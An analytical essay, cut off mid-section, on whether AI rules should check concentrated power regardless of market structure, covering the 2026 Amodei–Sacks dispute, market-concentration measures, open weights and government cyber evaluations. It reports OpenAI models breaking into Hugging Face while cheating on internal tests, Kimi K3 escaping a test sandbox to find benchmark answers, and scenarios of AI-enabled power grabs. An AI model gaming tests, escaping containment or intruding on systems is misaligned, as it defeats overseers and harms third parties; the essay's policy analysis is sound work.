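# Whether AI Governance Must Address Concentrated Power Under Any Market Structure

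## The dispute over AI and concentrated power

A handful of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Many people think this gives those companies too much power, or soon will, but they disagree about the remedy. Some want *decentralised development*, in which AI work is spread over many independent developers. They would pursue this through competition, public research, pooled computing and *open weights*, the release of a model's trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Others want *rules that hold under any market structure*, whose purpose and force do not depend on how many developers exist. They think somebody must be able to inspect and overrule a powerful AI developer however many rivals it has.

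As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer the strongest publicly available models. They are *frontier developers*, companies or state projects that train models at or near the highest current capability. This takes enormous amounts of *compute*, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. The best open-weight models come from Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI and trail the frontier by some months. Amazon and the French company Mistral also release open-weight models.

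### The exchange of August 2026

The disagreement became a public quarrel in mid-August 2026. Gavin Baker, who runs investments at Atreides Management, said on the podcast *All-In* that, according to people he trusted, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said Anthropic might at some point be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called the story "complete and utter nonsense", as Kahn reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (2026). Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic employee, also denied it, and Baker thanked him for setting the record straight. No one has produced evidence that Amodei made the remark, and the argument that followed does not depend on whether he did.

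Baker's larger point, roughly as the Japanese site TechFeed summarised it, was that if AI is dangerous, there are two options. It can be left to a few companies and politicians because it is too dangerous to spread, or spread as widely as possible because it is too dangerous to concentrate. Baker preferred to spread it, because history gives little reason to expect people with absolute power to treat others kindly. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?*, Baker also cited Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, for the claim that extreme concentration of AI power carries its own risks.

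Amodei replied on X on Saturday 15 August, calling the either/or "a false choice". He argued that people who equate regulation with concentrated power underrate how much fair procedures can disperse it. In what he called a crude analogy, he said that a court is stuffy, rather elitist and far more centralised than a crowd, yet a vulnerable person does better in front of a court than in front of a mob. Good institutions, he wrote, "vest power in ideas rather than people". He added that AI's structure tends to concentrate power whatever regulators do, and that open weights help with this but fall well short of a solution. He wanted rules that would address the risks of cyberattack, biological weapons and misaligned AI, constrain the frontier companies, and still leave room for open weights. He had already said in July that he did not support a ban on open-weight models, as Axios reported in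 *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

The sharpest reply came two days later from David Sacks, a host of *All-In*. Sacks is a longtime Silicon Valley investor who became a special adviser to the White House on AI and cryptocurrency, as Lichtenberg described in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (2025). By August 2026 he had left that post and was co-chair of the president's council of advisers on science and technology. Sacks wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while Sacks's own side thinks it is "too powerful to centralize". He called an agency that would test models before release a "DMV for AI", after the American motor vehicle offices known for long queues, and predicted that it would hold American companies back while China adopted no such constraint.

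Sacks also complained of a straw man. According to *分散还是集中？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, he said that the critics had never opposed all regulation, only rules that an industry uses to protect itself. He drew on the economist George Stigler's theory of *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. A regulated industry has a great deal at stake in each rule and can afford to lobby over it, whereas each member of the public has very little at stake and no organisation. Sacks argued that Anthropic understands this well, since it has hired senior AI officials from the Biden administration, built a large government affairs department and cultivated a network of like-minded groups.

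That evidence bears on Anthropic's ability to shape rules but shows little about what the rules would do. Amodei's evidence has the opposite weakness, because it comes from the text of laws and proposals. These often contain a *threshold*, a level of revenue, users, training compute or measured capability above which a legal duty applies. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI that Anthropic supported, has a revenue threshold of $500 million, and Amodei argued that exempting smaller firms in this way slows the leaders and helps their challengers. He may be right, but a law that favours small firms when it passes can serve large ones ten years later, after the regulator has come to depend on them for staff and expertise.

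All three have interests in this dispute, which don't refute their arguments but are a good reason not to take any of them on trust. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in a funding round in May 2026, and Kahn cited a Bloomberg report that its revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion. By late October the company had filed to sell shares to the public, as Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). A rule that hindered cheaper rivals could be worth a lot of money to its shareholders, and Anthropic was the only leading frontier laboratory that did not sign a July open letter in defence of open weights. Baker and Sacks are technology investors, and investors in fast-growing companies tend to benefit from light regulation. Baker had complained on the same podcast that Amodei's gloom was adding to opposition to new data centres.

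The dilemma assumes that regulating a technology means putting it in the hands of a few, a premise Baker did not defend. Kahn's counterexample is the restaurant trade. San Francisco regulates its restaurants closely and has more than 3,000 of them. Kahn grants that big chains find compliance easier than small restaurants do, but the small restaurants have survived. Regulation and competition can therefore coexist, though the example does not show that they would in AI, where a new company needs a data centre.

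### Market concentration and the concentration of power

The dispute is confusing partly because "concentrate" has two meanings, one economic and one political. *Market structure* is the number and size of firms supplying a market and how easily new ones can enter. *Market concentration* is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market's sales or capacity. *Concentration of power* here means the ability of a few people to make decisions that bind or harm many others who cannot effectively contest them.

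Advocates of decentralisation often have both market structure and power in mind. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) compares AI to railways, oil and electricity, which rearranged society around new infrastructure, and asks who gets access, who gets to build and who gets to decide. The first two questions are mostly about market structure, while the third is about power and can have a different answer.

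Economists have a standard measure for market concentration, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or HHI. To calculate it, square each firm's market share in per cent and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If four firms have market shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the squares of their shares are 1,600, 900, 400 and 100, which add up to an index of 3,000. Ten firms with 10 per cent each contribute 100 apiece, for an index of 1,000. A monopoly has the maximum index of 100², or 10,000.

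Squaring market shares gives large firms extra weight. If all *n* firms in a market are the same size, the index is 10,000 divided by *n*, so four equal firms would score 2,500. The four unequal firms score 3,000, and the extra 500 points come entirely from the inequality among them. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score, which is about 3.3 for the unequal market.

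Competition authorities use the index chiefly to judge mergers. When firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by 2*ab*, the difference between (*a* + *b*)² and *a*² + *b*². The Merger Guidelines that the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued in December 2023 treat a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The agencies presume that a merger may substantially lessen competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves the index above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30 per cent of the market. The 2010 guidelines were looser, setting the threshold for a highly concentrated market at 2,500 and for the rise at 200. Andrew Ferguson, who became the commission's chairman in January 2025, told its staff the following month that the 2023 guidelines remained in effect.

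In the four-firm market, a merger of the two smallest firms would raise the index by 2 × 20 × 10 = 400, to 3,400, and the agencies would presume harm. In the market with ten equal firms, a merger of any two would raise it by 200, to 1,200, well below the threshold for presuming harm.

These thresholds guide only the agencies' decisions about which mergers to challenge. The merging firms can rebut the presumption, and courts may disagree with the agencies. The thresholds do not apply to a firm that grows to 60 per cent of a market by making a better product, without merging with anyone. American monopoly law applies to such a firm only if it gains or keeps its position by excluding rivals.

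Applying the index to AI also requires defining the market. Shares of chatbot users, of sales to programmers and of training compute would give different figures for the same companies. The index treats each firm as independent, which is doubtful in an industry where Google competes with Anthropic and has also invested in it.

### Ten obedient firms and one answerable monopoly

Comparing two imagined countries suggests that the index would not measure how concentrated power is, even if we solved all those measurement problems.

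In a hypothetical country, ten AI companies each hold 10 per cent of the market. They compete hard on price and quality, and new firms enter every year. All of them must obey a single ruler, who decides which questions the models refuse to answer, which customers lose access and whose conversations the police may read. No court can review these orders. The market's Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of concentration, is 1,000, which would not worry a merger authority. But a dissident who loses access at one company cannot get it from the other nine, because they must follow the same order. If an eleventh firm of equal size joined, the index would fall to 909 without reducing the ruler's power.

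In the other country, one company supplies all the AI, and the index is 10,000. This company answers to several bodies it does not control. Courts can void its decisions and award damages. A regulator can enter its offices, read its records and halt a product. A board of independent trustees, whom the shareholders cannot remove, can dismiss the chief executive. The ordinary case against monopoly still applies, because prices are probably too high and the service is probably worse than it would be if the company had a competitor. But a customer whom the company cuts off can complain to someone with the power to make it reverse the decision.

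The monopoly has *accountability* in the full sense, meaning it must explain its decisions to someone who can obtain the facts and impose consequences. Some AI companies have recently admitted *embedded evaluators*, outside examiners who work inside the company with nearly the same access as staff. This helps supply the facts, but there are no consequences unless somebody can act on what the evaluators find.

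The comparison shows that market concentration and concentration of power can occur without each other, but not that they usually do. It assumes both the one ruler and the incorruptible regulator. A defender of decentralisation has an obvious reply, which is that real rulers find ten companies harder to command than one, and real monopolists wear their regulators down. Baker and Sacks are best read as making a causal claim of this sort. They think dispersed technology makes it harder for anyone to gather unchecked power, and that an agency strong enough to license AI will end up in partnership with the firms it licenses. That claim could be true, but it needs evidence about how companies and governments behave, which definitions and indices cannot supply.

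### What unchecked power does to people

The political philosopher Philip Pettit has given the most developed account of what is wrong in the country with the ruler. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit argues that freedom is the absence of domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in the other's choices without having to consider the other's interests or opinions. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he restates the idea, arguing that power dominates the people subject to it when they do not control how it is exercised.

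Pettit's stock example is a slave whose kindly master never beats him and lets him do as he likes. Pettit thinks this slave is plainly unfree, though he would count as free if freedom meant freedom from interference. The slave can act only with the master's permission, has to watch the master's moods, and would be wise to flatter him. He is unfree because the master always has the power to interfere, and good behaviour does not reduce that power.

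If Pettit is right, neither a company's record of decent conduct nor the good intentions of the people who run it can settle whether it has too much power. In a podcast interview reported by Fortune (2026), Amodei said he was uneasy about how quickly and accidentally a few AI companies came to hold so much power, and spoke of "a certain randomness" in who ends up in charge. His unease may well be sincere, but in Pettit's terms it is a fact about the master's character, so it cannot settle whether these companies have too much power.

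The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) uses only market shares, so it doesn't measure whether anyone can make a firm stop or whether a single authority controls all the firms.

Market structure still matters under Pettit's theory. Pettit argued in *Freedom in the Market* (2006) that a worker with many possible employers has less to fear from any one of them. Robert Taylor's *Exit Left* (2017) builds on that idea to defend competition and easy exit as remedies for domination. Similarly, an AI company's customers have some control over how it treats them if they can easily switch to a truly independent rival. Exit is much less useful to people who were never customers. A patient whose hospital is disabled by an AI-assisted cyberattack cannot protect himself by switching to another AI developer, however many there are.

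Two philosophical objections to the theory matter for AI. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer hold that a person's freedom depends on how probable interference is, so a master who will almost certainly never interfere barely reduces it. Applied to an AI company, their view would focus on how likely misuse is. Outsiders can hardly estimate that without inspections, which an unchecked company is free to refuse, so in practice their view and the theory recommend rather similar arrangements. Thomas Simpson's objection is harder to accommodate. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), Simpson argues that any group strong enough to restrain the powerful is also strong enough to dominate individuals. A regulator that can shut down the world's largest AI company also has considerable power, and somebody has to be able to contest its decisions.

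### Three routes to extreme concentration

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the organisation Forethought, thinks advanced AI could create an unprecedented situation in which a very small group makes all the important decisions about the future. She made this case in an interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025. *Extreme power concentration*, a long article from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, covers the same material.

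Power is still spread fairly widely. 80,000 Hours points out that more than two billion people live in electoral democracies, the largest national economy accounts for at most a quarter of the world's income, and the biggest company takes in less than 1 per cent. Hadshar traces this to the need for cooperation. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and running Amazon takes about 1.5 million. Anyone who wants to do something on that scale has to persuade many people to help, and they can refuse. If AI systems could do the work instead, that limit would disappear. A billionaire today also finds it slow and awkward to turn money into labour, because people have particular skills, dislike certain jobs and are hard to coordinate in large numbers. AI workers could be copied for the price of the compute, so wealth would buy the capacity to act much more directly.

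From there Hadshar describes three routes, and expects some mixture of them.

The most dramatic scenario is a power grab, in which a small group uses AI to seize control of an existing institution, for instance through a coup. This could equally happen inside a company, if one faction replaced the staff with AI systems loyal to it.

Economic inequality could concentrate power more quietly. Governments have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, who work, pay taxes and sometimes rebel. If most public revenue came from AI companies, that reason would weaken, even in a country that still held elections. In a more extreme scenario, one company or country monopolizes the best AI and grows faster than everyone else for long enough to become richer than the rest of the world combined.

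Of the possible routes to concentrated power, researchers have studied the erosion of public understanding least. Companies and governments may keep their most capable systems secret. Events may move too fast for anyone to follow without AI help, and the AI advisers people then rely on may favour the companies that built them, whether by design or by neglect. Hadshar worries less about the general public's understanding than about that of narrower groups, such as journalists and judges, who need good information to act as checks on the powerful.

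In her picture of how this might look in the United States, elections continue and there is no coup. Party insiders choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems, which favor people acceptable to the large technology companies. Few voters have jobs, and they support whoever promises the most generous payments. A small group decides foreign policy and investment. The vote, the courts and the right to strike still exist but have little effect, in the case of strikes because employers no longer need the workers.

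Hadshar says that if AI stopped at the level of late 2025, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, within the historical range. The argument therefore depends mostly on the forecast that AI will come to do nearly all human work. Almost everyone, including most of today's elites, would lose from the outcome, and people who stand to lose that much usually resist. Hadshar accepts that this is the strongest objection, but answers that they may not see it coming in time, particularly if their understanding of events has already suffered. That is plausible, but it makes the argument rely heavily on the least studied of the three routes. 80,000 Hours adds that power might also stay dispersed because AI that improves AI may bring only modest gains, which would let rivals catch up, or because a would-be usurper may not trust the systems enough to use them. It calls the economic routes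 "quite speculative" but still ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world.

The number of developers matters more on some of these routes than on others. A company can outgrow the rest of the world only if no rival can close its lead, so competition directly affects that danger. Competition might also help with biased advisers, provided that rival advisers have different biases. It does much less to keep governments dependent on their citizens, since a state funded by taxes on AI companies needs its voters no more when there are ten companies than when there is one. A faction that takes over a government gains the government's existing authority over every company in the country. Stronger public oversight could increase this last risk because, as Hadshar acknowledges, supervision that stops a laboratory from seizing power also gives officials more power to abuse.

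## The argument for decentralised development

People who want AI development spread over many hands rely on some combination of four claims.

1. Concentrated control of AI is itself among the gravest risks.
2. Closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, are not safe by default, because they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot see.
3. Wide access to capable models helps defenders at least as much as attackers.
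4. Rules for frontier AI entrench the companies that already lead.

How many of these claims an advocate needs depends on whether decentralisation is meant to supplement rules, such as safety tests and inspections, or replace them, on the theory that many developers will check one another well enough to make a regulator unnecessary. Only someone who wants to replace rules needs the claim about incumbents, because if rules left competition intact there would be little reason not to have both. The claim about attackers and defenders matters mainly for open weights, since a government can pay for university computing or help new competitors without giving anyone a dangerous model.

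### Who wants AI spread out

The best-known statement of the case is an open letter from industry, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios, the Trump administration was weighing action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of stealing American research through *distillation*, the training of one model on the outputs of another. A group of technology companies published the letter in response on 24 July, and more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August.

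The signatories asked the US government to give startups and researchers more compute, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defended distillation as an ordinary technique. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, called this defence the one surprising part of a letter that otherwise aimed to prevent limits on open weights.

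Most of the signatories would make money from the policy they recommend. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips. Amazon, CoreWeave and Microsoft rent out computing power, and Together AI and Fireworks run open models for paying customers. Gavin Baker's Atreides Management and the venture investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator also signed. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) noted that every user of an open model needs chips to run it, which suits Nvidia as OpenAI and Anthropic try to depend on it less. The president of Replit, which builds its products on other companies' models, told her that Chinese models would put welcome pressure on prices.

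OpenAI and Google are more surprising signatories, because they sell closed models and the letter warns against leaving advanced AI "behind a small number of closed models". They joined a day or two late, and the letter doesn't commit them to publishing anything. Forlini suspects that OpenAI was mostly worried about officials deciding which models a company may sell.

A second group comes from open science and cares less about products than about who can do research. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the teaching and research group fast.ai, set out an early version of its case in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). He attacked *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper many of whose authors had connections to OpenAI or Google. The white paper had proposed safety standards for the most capable models, and perhaps licences. Andy Konwinski, who called for a public research effort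 three years after Howard's essay, also belongs to this group, although he co-founded Databricks and Perplexity, which both signed the industry letter.

Community-governance groups have a different aim, which is to give the people a system affects a say in whether anyone builds it. Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in 2021, after losing her job at Google in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. In March 2023 she and three co-authors of that paper wrote that AI companies were rapidly centralising power, and called for regulation to make them disclose their training data. Community control can also mean less openness. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built speech recognition from recordings that its community donated, and it restricts use of the data so that outside companies cannot sell the language back to its speakers.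 From this point of view, letting anyone download a trillion-parameter model does not give the people it affects a say in a distant company's decision to build it.

### Concentrated control as a danger in itself

Howard gives the fullest argument that concentration is dangerous. Howard argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a pen or a computer. A regulator who insists on safety will therefore let the public use only a narrow, supervised service. The developer's own staff keep the full model, which they can retrain, take apart and use to build its successor faster than any outsider could. Their lead grows, and so does everyone else's incentive to join them, bribe them or steal from them. Howard expects such a large gap in power to end in violence or subservience, as large gaps have before.

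Konwinski makes a less dramatic argument, based on costs. Training a new frontier model now costs billions of dollars, so the universities whose research made these systems possible can hardly work on them. He thinks a company that alone controls access starts to see itself as the technology's governor, and he cites Anthropic, which covertly limited customers who trained rival models and later withdrew the limits. He grants that many people at the leading laboratories are thoughtful and serious, but argues that "good intentions are not a governance system". This is close to Pettit's point about the kindly master.

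Concentration makes it easy for a government to take an AI model away from its users. In June 2026 the Trump administration, citing security concerns, effectively forced two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market, as Forlini recounts. When a company keeps a model on its own servers, an official can cut off every customer by pressuring that one firm. Nobody can do that to weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. Advocates of openness can fairly count this in their favour, but it also worries their opponents, because if the official is right about the danger, the downloaded model stays dangerous.

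Few in the dispute deny that concentrated control is a grave risk, but the serious objection is that openness may not address the worst cases. In a reply to the letter that Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei said that his main fear was an authoritarian government with better AI than the United States, which might use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. Such a government could train the model in secret and give it only to its army and security ministry. Open weights elsewhere would do little to help the people living under that government.

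In his essay, Howard estimated that training a leading model cost around $100 million, which any very large company could afford, and he thought volunteers could train big models together by pooling their gaming computers. If training now costs billions, he was right to fear concentration, but his remedy has become much harder to carry out.

### Failures that outsiders cannot see

The signatories say that closed models can be breached or misused, or can fail without anyone outside noticing. They had a recent example from the weekend of 11 July 2026, when an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, and reached some internal datasets and credentials. SC Media reported that the intruder took more than 17,000 actions and that Hugging Face caught it with its own AI monitoring system.

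The attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI's models, which were trying to cheat on internal tests. Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI as saying that several models were involved, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it had not yet released. Outside researchers could not have examined the unreleased model beforehand because it was available only inside OpenAI.

This is good evidence that closed models are not safe by default, but much weaker evidence that publishing weights would have helped. A developer that plans to publish its model's weights still has to test the model privately first, and things can go wrong at that stage. Open models also misbehave in similar ways. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online.

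Closed developers can also do more after a failure. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, lists what a company can do while it controls access: watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. Once the company publishes the weights, it permanently loses these options, and anyone who downloads the model can strip out the safeguards. The letter's signatories concede most of this, accepting that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace.

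Open weights let outsiders examine a model without the developer's permission. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, reports in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that its staff downloaded this Chinese model and ran it on their own servers. They had to access the closed American models through the developers' systems. To measure those models' full capabilities, they also used versions with some safeguards switched off, which the public cannot get. Universities have no such arrangement. But a law could compel companies to admit examiners, so outsiders' inability to see inside closed models is about as strong a reason for compulsory inspection as for open weights.

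A related worry is that dependence on a few models creates single points of failure. Howard quotes research groups at Stanford and Princeton that raised it in 2023, and the 2026 signatories repeat it. If half the country's hospitals use one company's model, one flaw can affect them all at once. Having more developers would reduce this risk. Open weights might help less than they seem to, because thousands of products can depend on the same popular free model, and its developer cannot patch copies it does not control.

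### Attackers and defenders

The intrusion at Hugging Face also supplies the best evidence that wide access helps defenders. The company's staff had to feed a large amount of hostile material to an AI model to work out what the intruder had done. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried leading commercial models, whose guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Fortune later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own machines so that no stolen credentials left the company, and finished in hours what would normally have taken days.

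Hugging Face has an interest here, since its business is hosting open models and it signed the letter. But the story is plausible, and embarrassing for the closed companies. Defenders can't wait for an account manager to respond during an attack. Closed companies could vet security teams in advance and give them less restricted versions of their models. That would meet much of the need, though the companies would then decide who counts as a defender.

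Howard argues more generally that most people are not criminals, so if everyone has a powerful model, most of the effort will go into protection. But outnumbering attackers is decisive only when attack and defence take about the same effort. Even a thousand careful people may be unable to undo the harm done by one careless or malicious person.

Amodei presses this objection in his reply. He agrees with much of the letter, including its claims that open weights widen access and strengthen competition for some uses. But he does not accept that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite "at least as likely". In biology, for example, he argues that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with easily obtained materials. Defence would require developing, making and distributing vaccines or treatments,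 which took enormous effort during Covid-19 and which he calls a multi-year task at best.

A programmer who finds a software flaw can write a repair and copy it to a million computers at almost no cost, although many owners are slow to install it. Better AI speeds up nearly every part of that work. It can also speed up the design of a vaccine, but people must still test the vaccine, manufacture it and give it to whole populations. So the defenders' advantage may exist in computer security but not in biology, and an open-weight release includes abilities in both fields unless the developer has managed to remove one of them.

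Constantin reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained on the uncut data solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, the released version 81 per cent, and the older Kimi K3 33.3 per cent. General progress had therefore added far more hacking ability than the cuts removed. A rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 per cent, so an attacker could choose the model whose maker had held back less. One company's restraint does only limited good in a market of many developers, which is an argument for some common rule.

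### How close the open models are

How much this matters depends on what open models can do, which government institutes in Britain (AISI) and the United States (CAISI) have measured several times in 2026. AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short hacking tasks, pitched at levels from a technically minded beginner to a specialist with ten years' experience. Models had five attempts at each task. The second used simulated computer networks that a model had to attack from start to finish without help. The best known of these networks, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. CAISI's study of GLM-5.2 was broader and included mathematics, science and software engineering.

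In December AISI returned to the question using three new networks with stronger security (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
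| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall capability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | New simulated networks (AISI) | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | about 4 months |

Through most of 2025 AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking ability, so the open models narrowed the gap, which has since stayed about the same. They are also cheaper to use. A full attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

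Between those two studies, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together, and CAISI (2026) published the results in July. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two best closed models had done so in six and seven. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, while the leading models gained it in about half the cases. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

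These networks were easier targets than real ones. In the summer tests, nobody was defending them, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

The evidence on biology is thinner. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. The test did not check whether the answers were correct, so it does not show how much such a model would actually help someone trying to make a weapon, which is the question Amodei cares about most.

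Both sides of the argument can cite the lag of several months between closed and open models. AISI treats it as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before attackers get equally capable free ones. Defenders would lose this head start if every frontier developer published its weights on the first day, which is a strong reason to doubt that immediate openness favours defenders, even in computer security. Yet only defenders whom a closed company has chosen to serve get the head start, and in July Hugging Face was not one of them. The lag also shows that keeping dangerous abilities inside a few companies can delay their spread only briefly, at least while Chinese developers go on releasing their models.

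### Do rules protect the leaders?

The more familiar of Howard's two arguments against licensing is that it restricts entry to the market. If a company needs permission to build a model as good as the current best, the companies that already have such models face fewer challengers. The licensing board also becomes an obvious target for regulatory capture, because it decides who may build the most powerful technology in the world.

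Howard describes a mechanism but does not measure its size, which would depend on how the cost of complying with a rule compares with a developer's budget. In an invented example, if safety tests cost $20 million, they would add 1 per cent to the cost of a $2 billion model, which is very unlikely to deter a company that could raise the $2 billion. For a university group with $2 million, the same tests would cost ten times its entire budget. A rule that applied to both would do what Howard fears, but a rule with a threshold between them would exempt the university group. Amodei favours a threshold. In his reply, he welcomed industry proposals to test only the most capable models and to exempt startups and academic groups that build less capable ones.

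Government reviews can also block a release, however rich the company, or delay it, which can be expensive in a business where a lead lasts a few months. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the company had to work "very closely with the government" before it released GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Forlini points out that such reviews add time, effort and uncertainty to every release. A new company, unlike a large one, probably cannot keep a staff in Washington to deal with them.

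Howard also makes an argument specific to open weights, which Amodei's thresholds do not address. If two identical models, one closed and one open, pass the same examination, only the closed model's developer can promise to supervise how people use it, because anyone can download the open model and retrain it. Any rule that requires assurances about later use will therefore keep open-weight models out of the frontier, even if it never mentions them.

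Amodei's main proposal is to require tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He prefers this to a ban on open weights, which he says would protect American companies from competition without stopping criminals. Every developer would face the same tests, but a bad result would restrict open developers more. A closed developer could add filters and monitoring and release the model anyway, while an open developer would have to remove the dangerous ability or keep the weights private. That difference is justified if the danger is real, but it would also benefit Anthropic, which is a reason to want somebody other than the closed companies to design the tests. Amodei hopes that research on modular training, some of it by Anthropic and the firm AE Studio, will narrow the difference by making open models safer.

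He also admits that testing has to be global to work, which would require the Chinese government's agreement. He thinks agreement is possible on biological weapons, because they threaten China too. Without it, American rules would bind American open-weight developers but not the Chinese developers of the strongest open models. The signatories' warning that restrictions could drive innovation overseas is most persuasive here.

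### Alongside rules or instead of them

Howard defends decentralisation as a substitute for rules on developing models. He would still hold people liable for what they do with AI, require them to disclose when they connect it to sensitive infrastructure, and insist on safety checks beforehand in the riskiest cases. But he maintains that a model harms nobody until somebody uses it, so developing one "cannot be a harmful activity". The Hugging Face intrusion is a fairly direct counterexample, because an unreleased model took part while its developer was testing it. Howard could reply that testing is a kind of use, but then rules on use would have to apply inside the laboratory, and little would remain of his distinction between use and development.

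He also advised waiting, partly because one analysis put the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 below 1 per cent. Three years later, a free model could sometimes carry out a complete attack on a small simulated company. Even if transformative general AI does not arrive by 2043, there is less time to learn from experience than he supposed.

The letter's signatories are harder to classify. They accept targeted laws against the unlawful extraction of other companies' models, and they want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". In effect, they offer openness as a substitute for precautionary limits and would let the law respond after harm occurs. Most product regulation developed this way, and it works tolerably well when the first accident is small and someone can repair the damage, but an engineered pandemic would cause vast and irreparable harm. Baker also treats decentralisation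 as a substitute, presenting the choice as either/or, while Sacks rejects a testing agency but accepts some other rules.

Gebru and her co-authors want regulation first, with community control added to it. Amodei starts from the other side but also treats decentralisation as a supplement to regulation, since he would allow open weights for any model that passes the tests.

Konwinski defends the supplement most clearly. He takes cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously, says he does not want "openness at all costs", and makes no argument against safety rules. He proposes a *research commons*, where scientists from many universities and companies would share frontier-scale compute, access to the best models and technical support. Governments, philanthropists and willing firms would pay for it. He thinks safety depends on correcting errors, as in medicine and aviation, and that more people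 should be able to find them. His precedent is the internet, which stayed open because people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed it so that anyone could build on it without asking permission.

Konwinski concedes that the commons would never match the budgets of the largest companies, but hopes that smaller budgets will lead its researchers to methods the companies have overlooked. That is possible, and independent scientists with good equipment could check a company's safety claims even if their own models were less advanced. But the commons would need state-of-the-art models to study, and the companies that own them would have to agree to provide access or be required to by law. Someone would also have to decide which researchers get computing time, and Konwinski does not say who would supervise that decision. If the commons ever trained a frontier model, the case for testing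 it before release would be the same as for any other developer's.

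## Whether decentralised development would spread power

Amodei thinks that open weights mostly move power around instead of dispersing it. In his August post, he traced AI's tendency to concentrate power to *scaling laws*, the regular improvement of models as developers train them with more compute. If more compute reliably produces a better model, whoever can afford the most compute will have the best models. He wrote that open weights would shift the concentration "somewhat to those with the most compute and chips", by which he meant roughly the frontier laboratories and perhaps the hardware companies. This view suits his interests as the head of a frontier laboratory, but it can be checked.

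AI reaches its users through a chain of suppliers. Chip makers sell to cloud companies, which rent computing power to developers. Developers train and release models, and other firms build applications on them. Openness matters a great deal at some points in this chain and very little at others.

### Why training favours a few firms

Economists expect few suppliers wherever a product costs a lot to create and little to copy. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, apply this to AI. A developer spends a fortune on training before it has a single customer, and then comparatively little each time somebody uses the model. Its average cost per unit of service is

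F/q + c

where *F* is the cost of training, *q* is the number of units the firm sells, and *c* is the cost of supplying one more.

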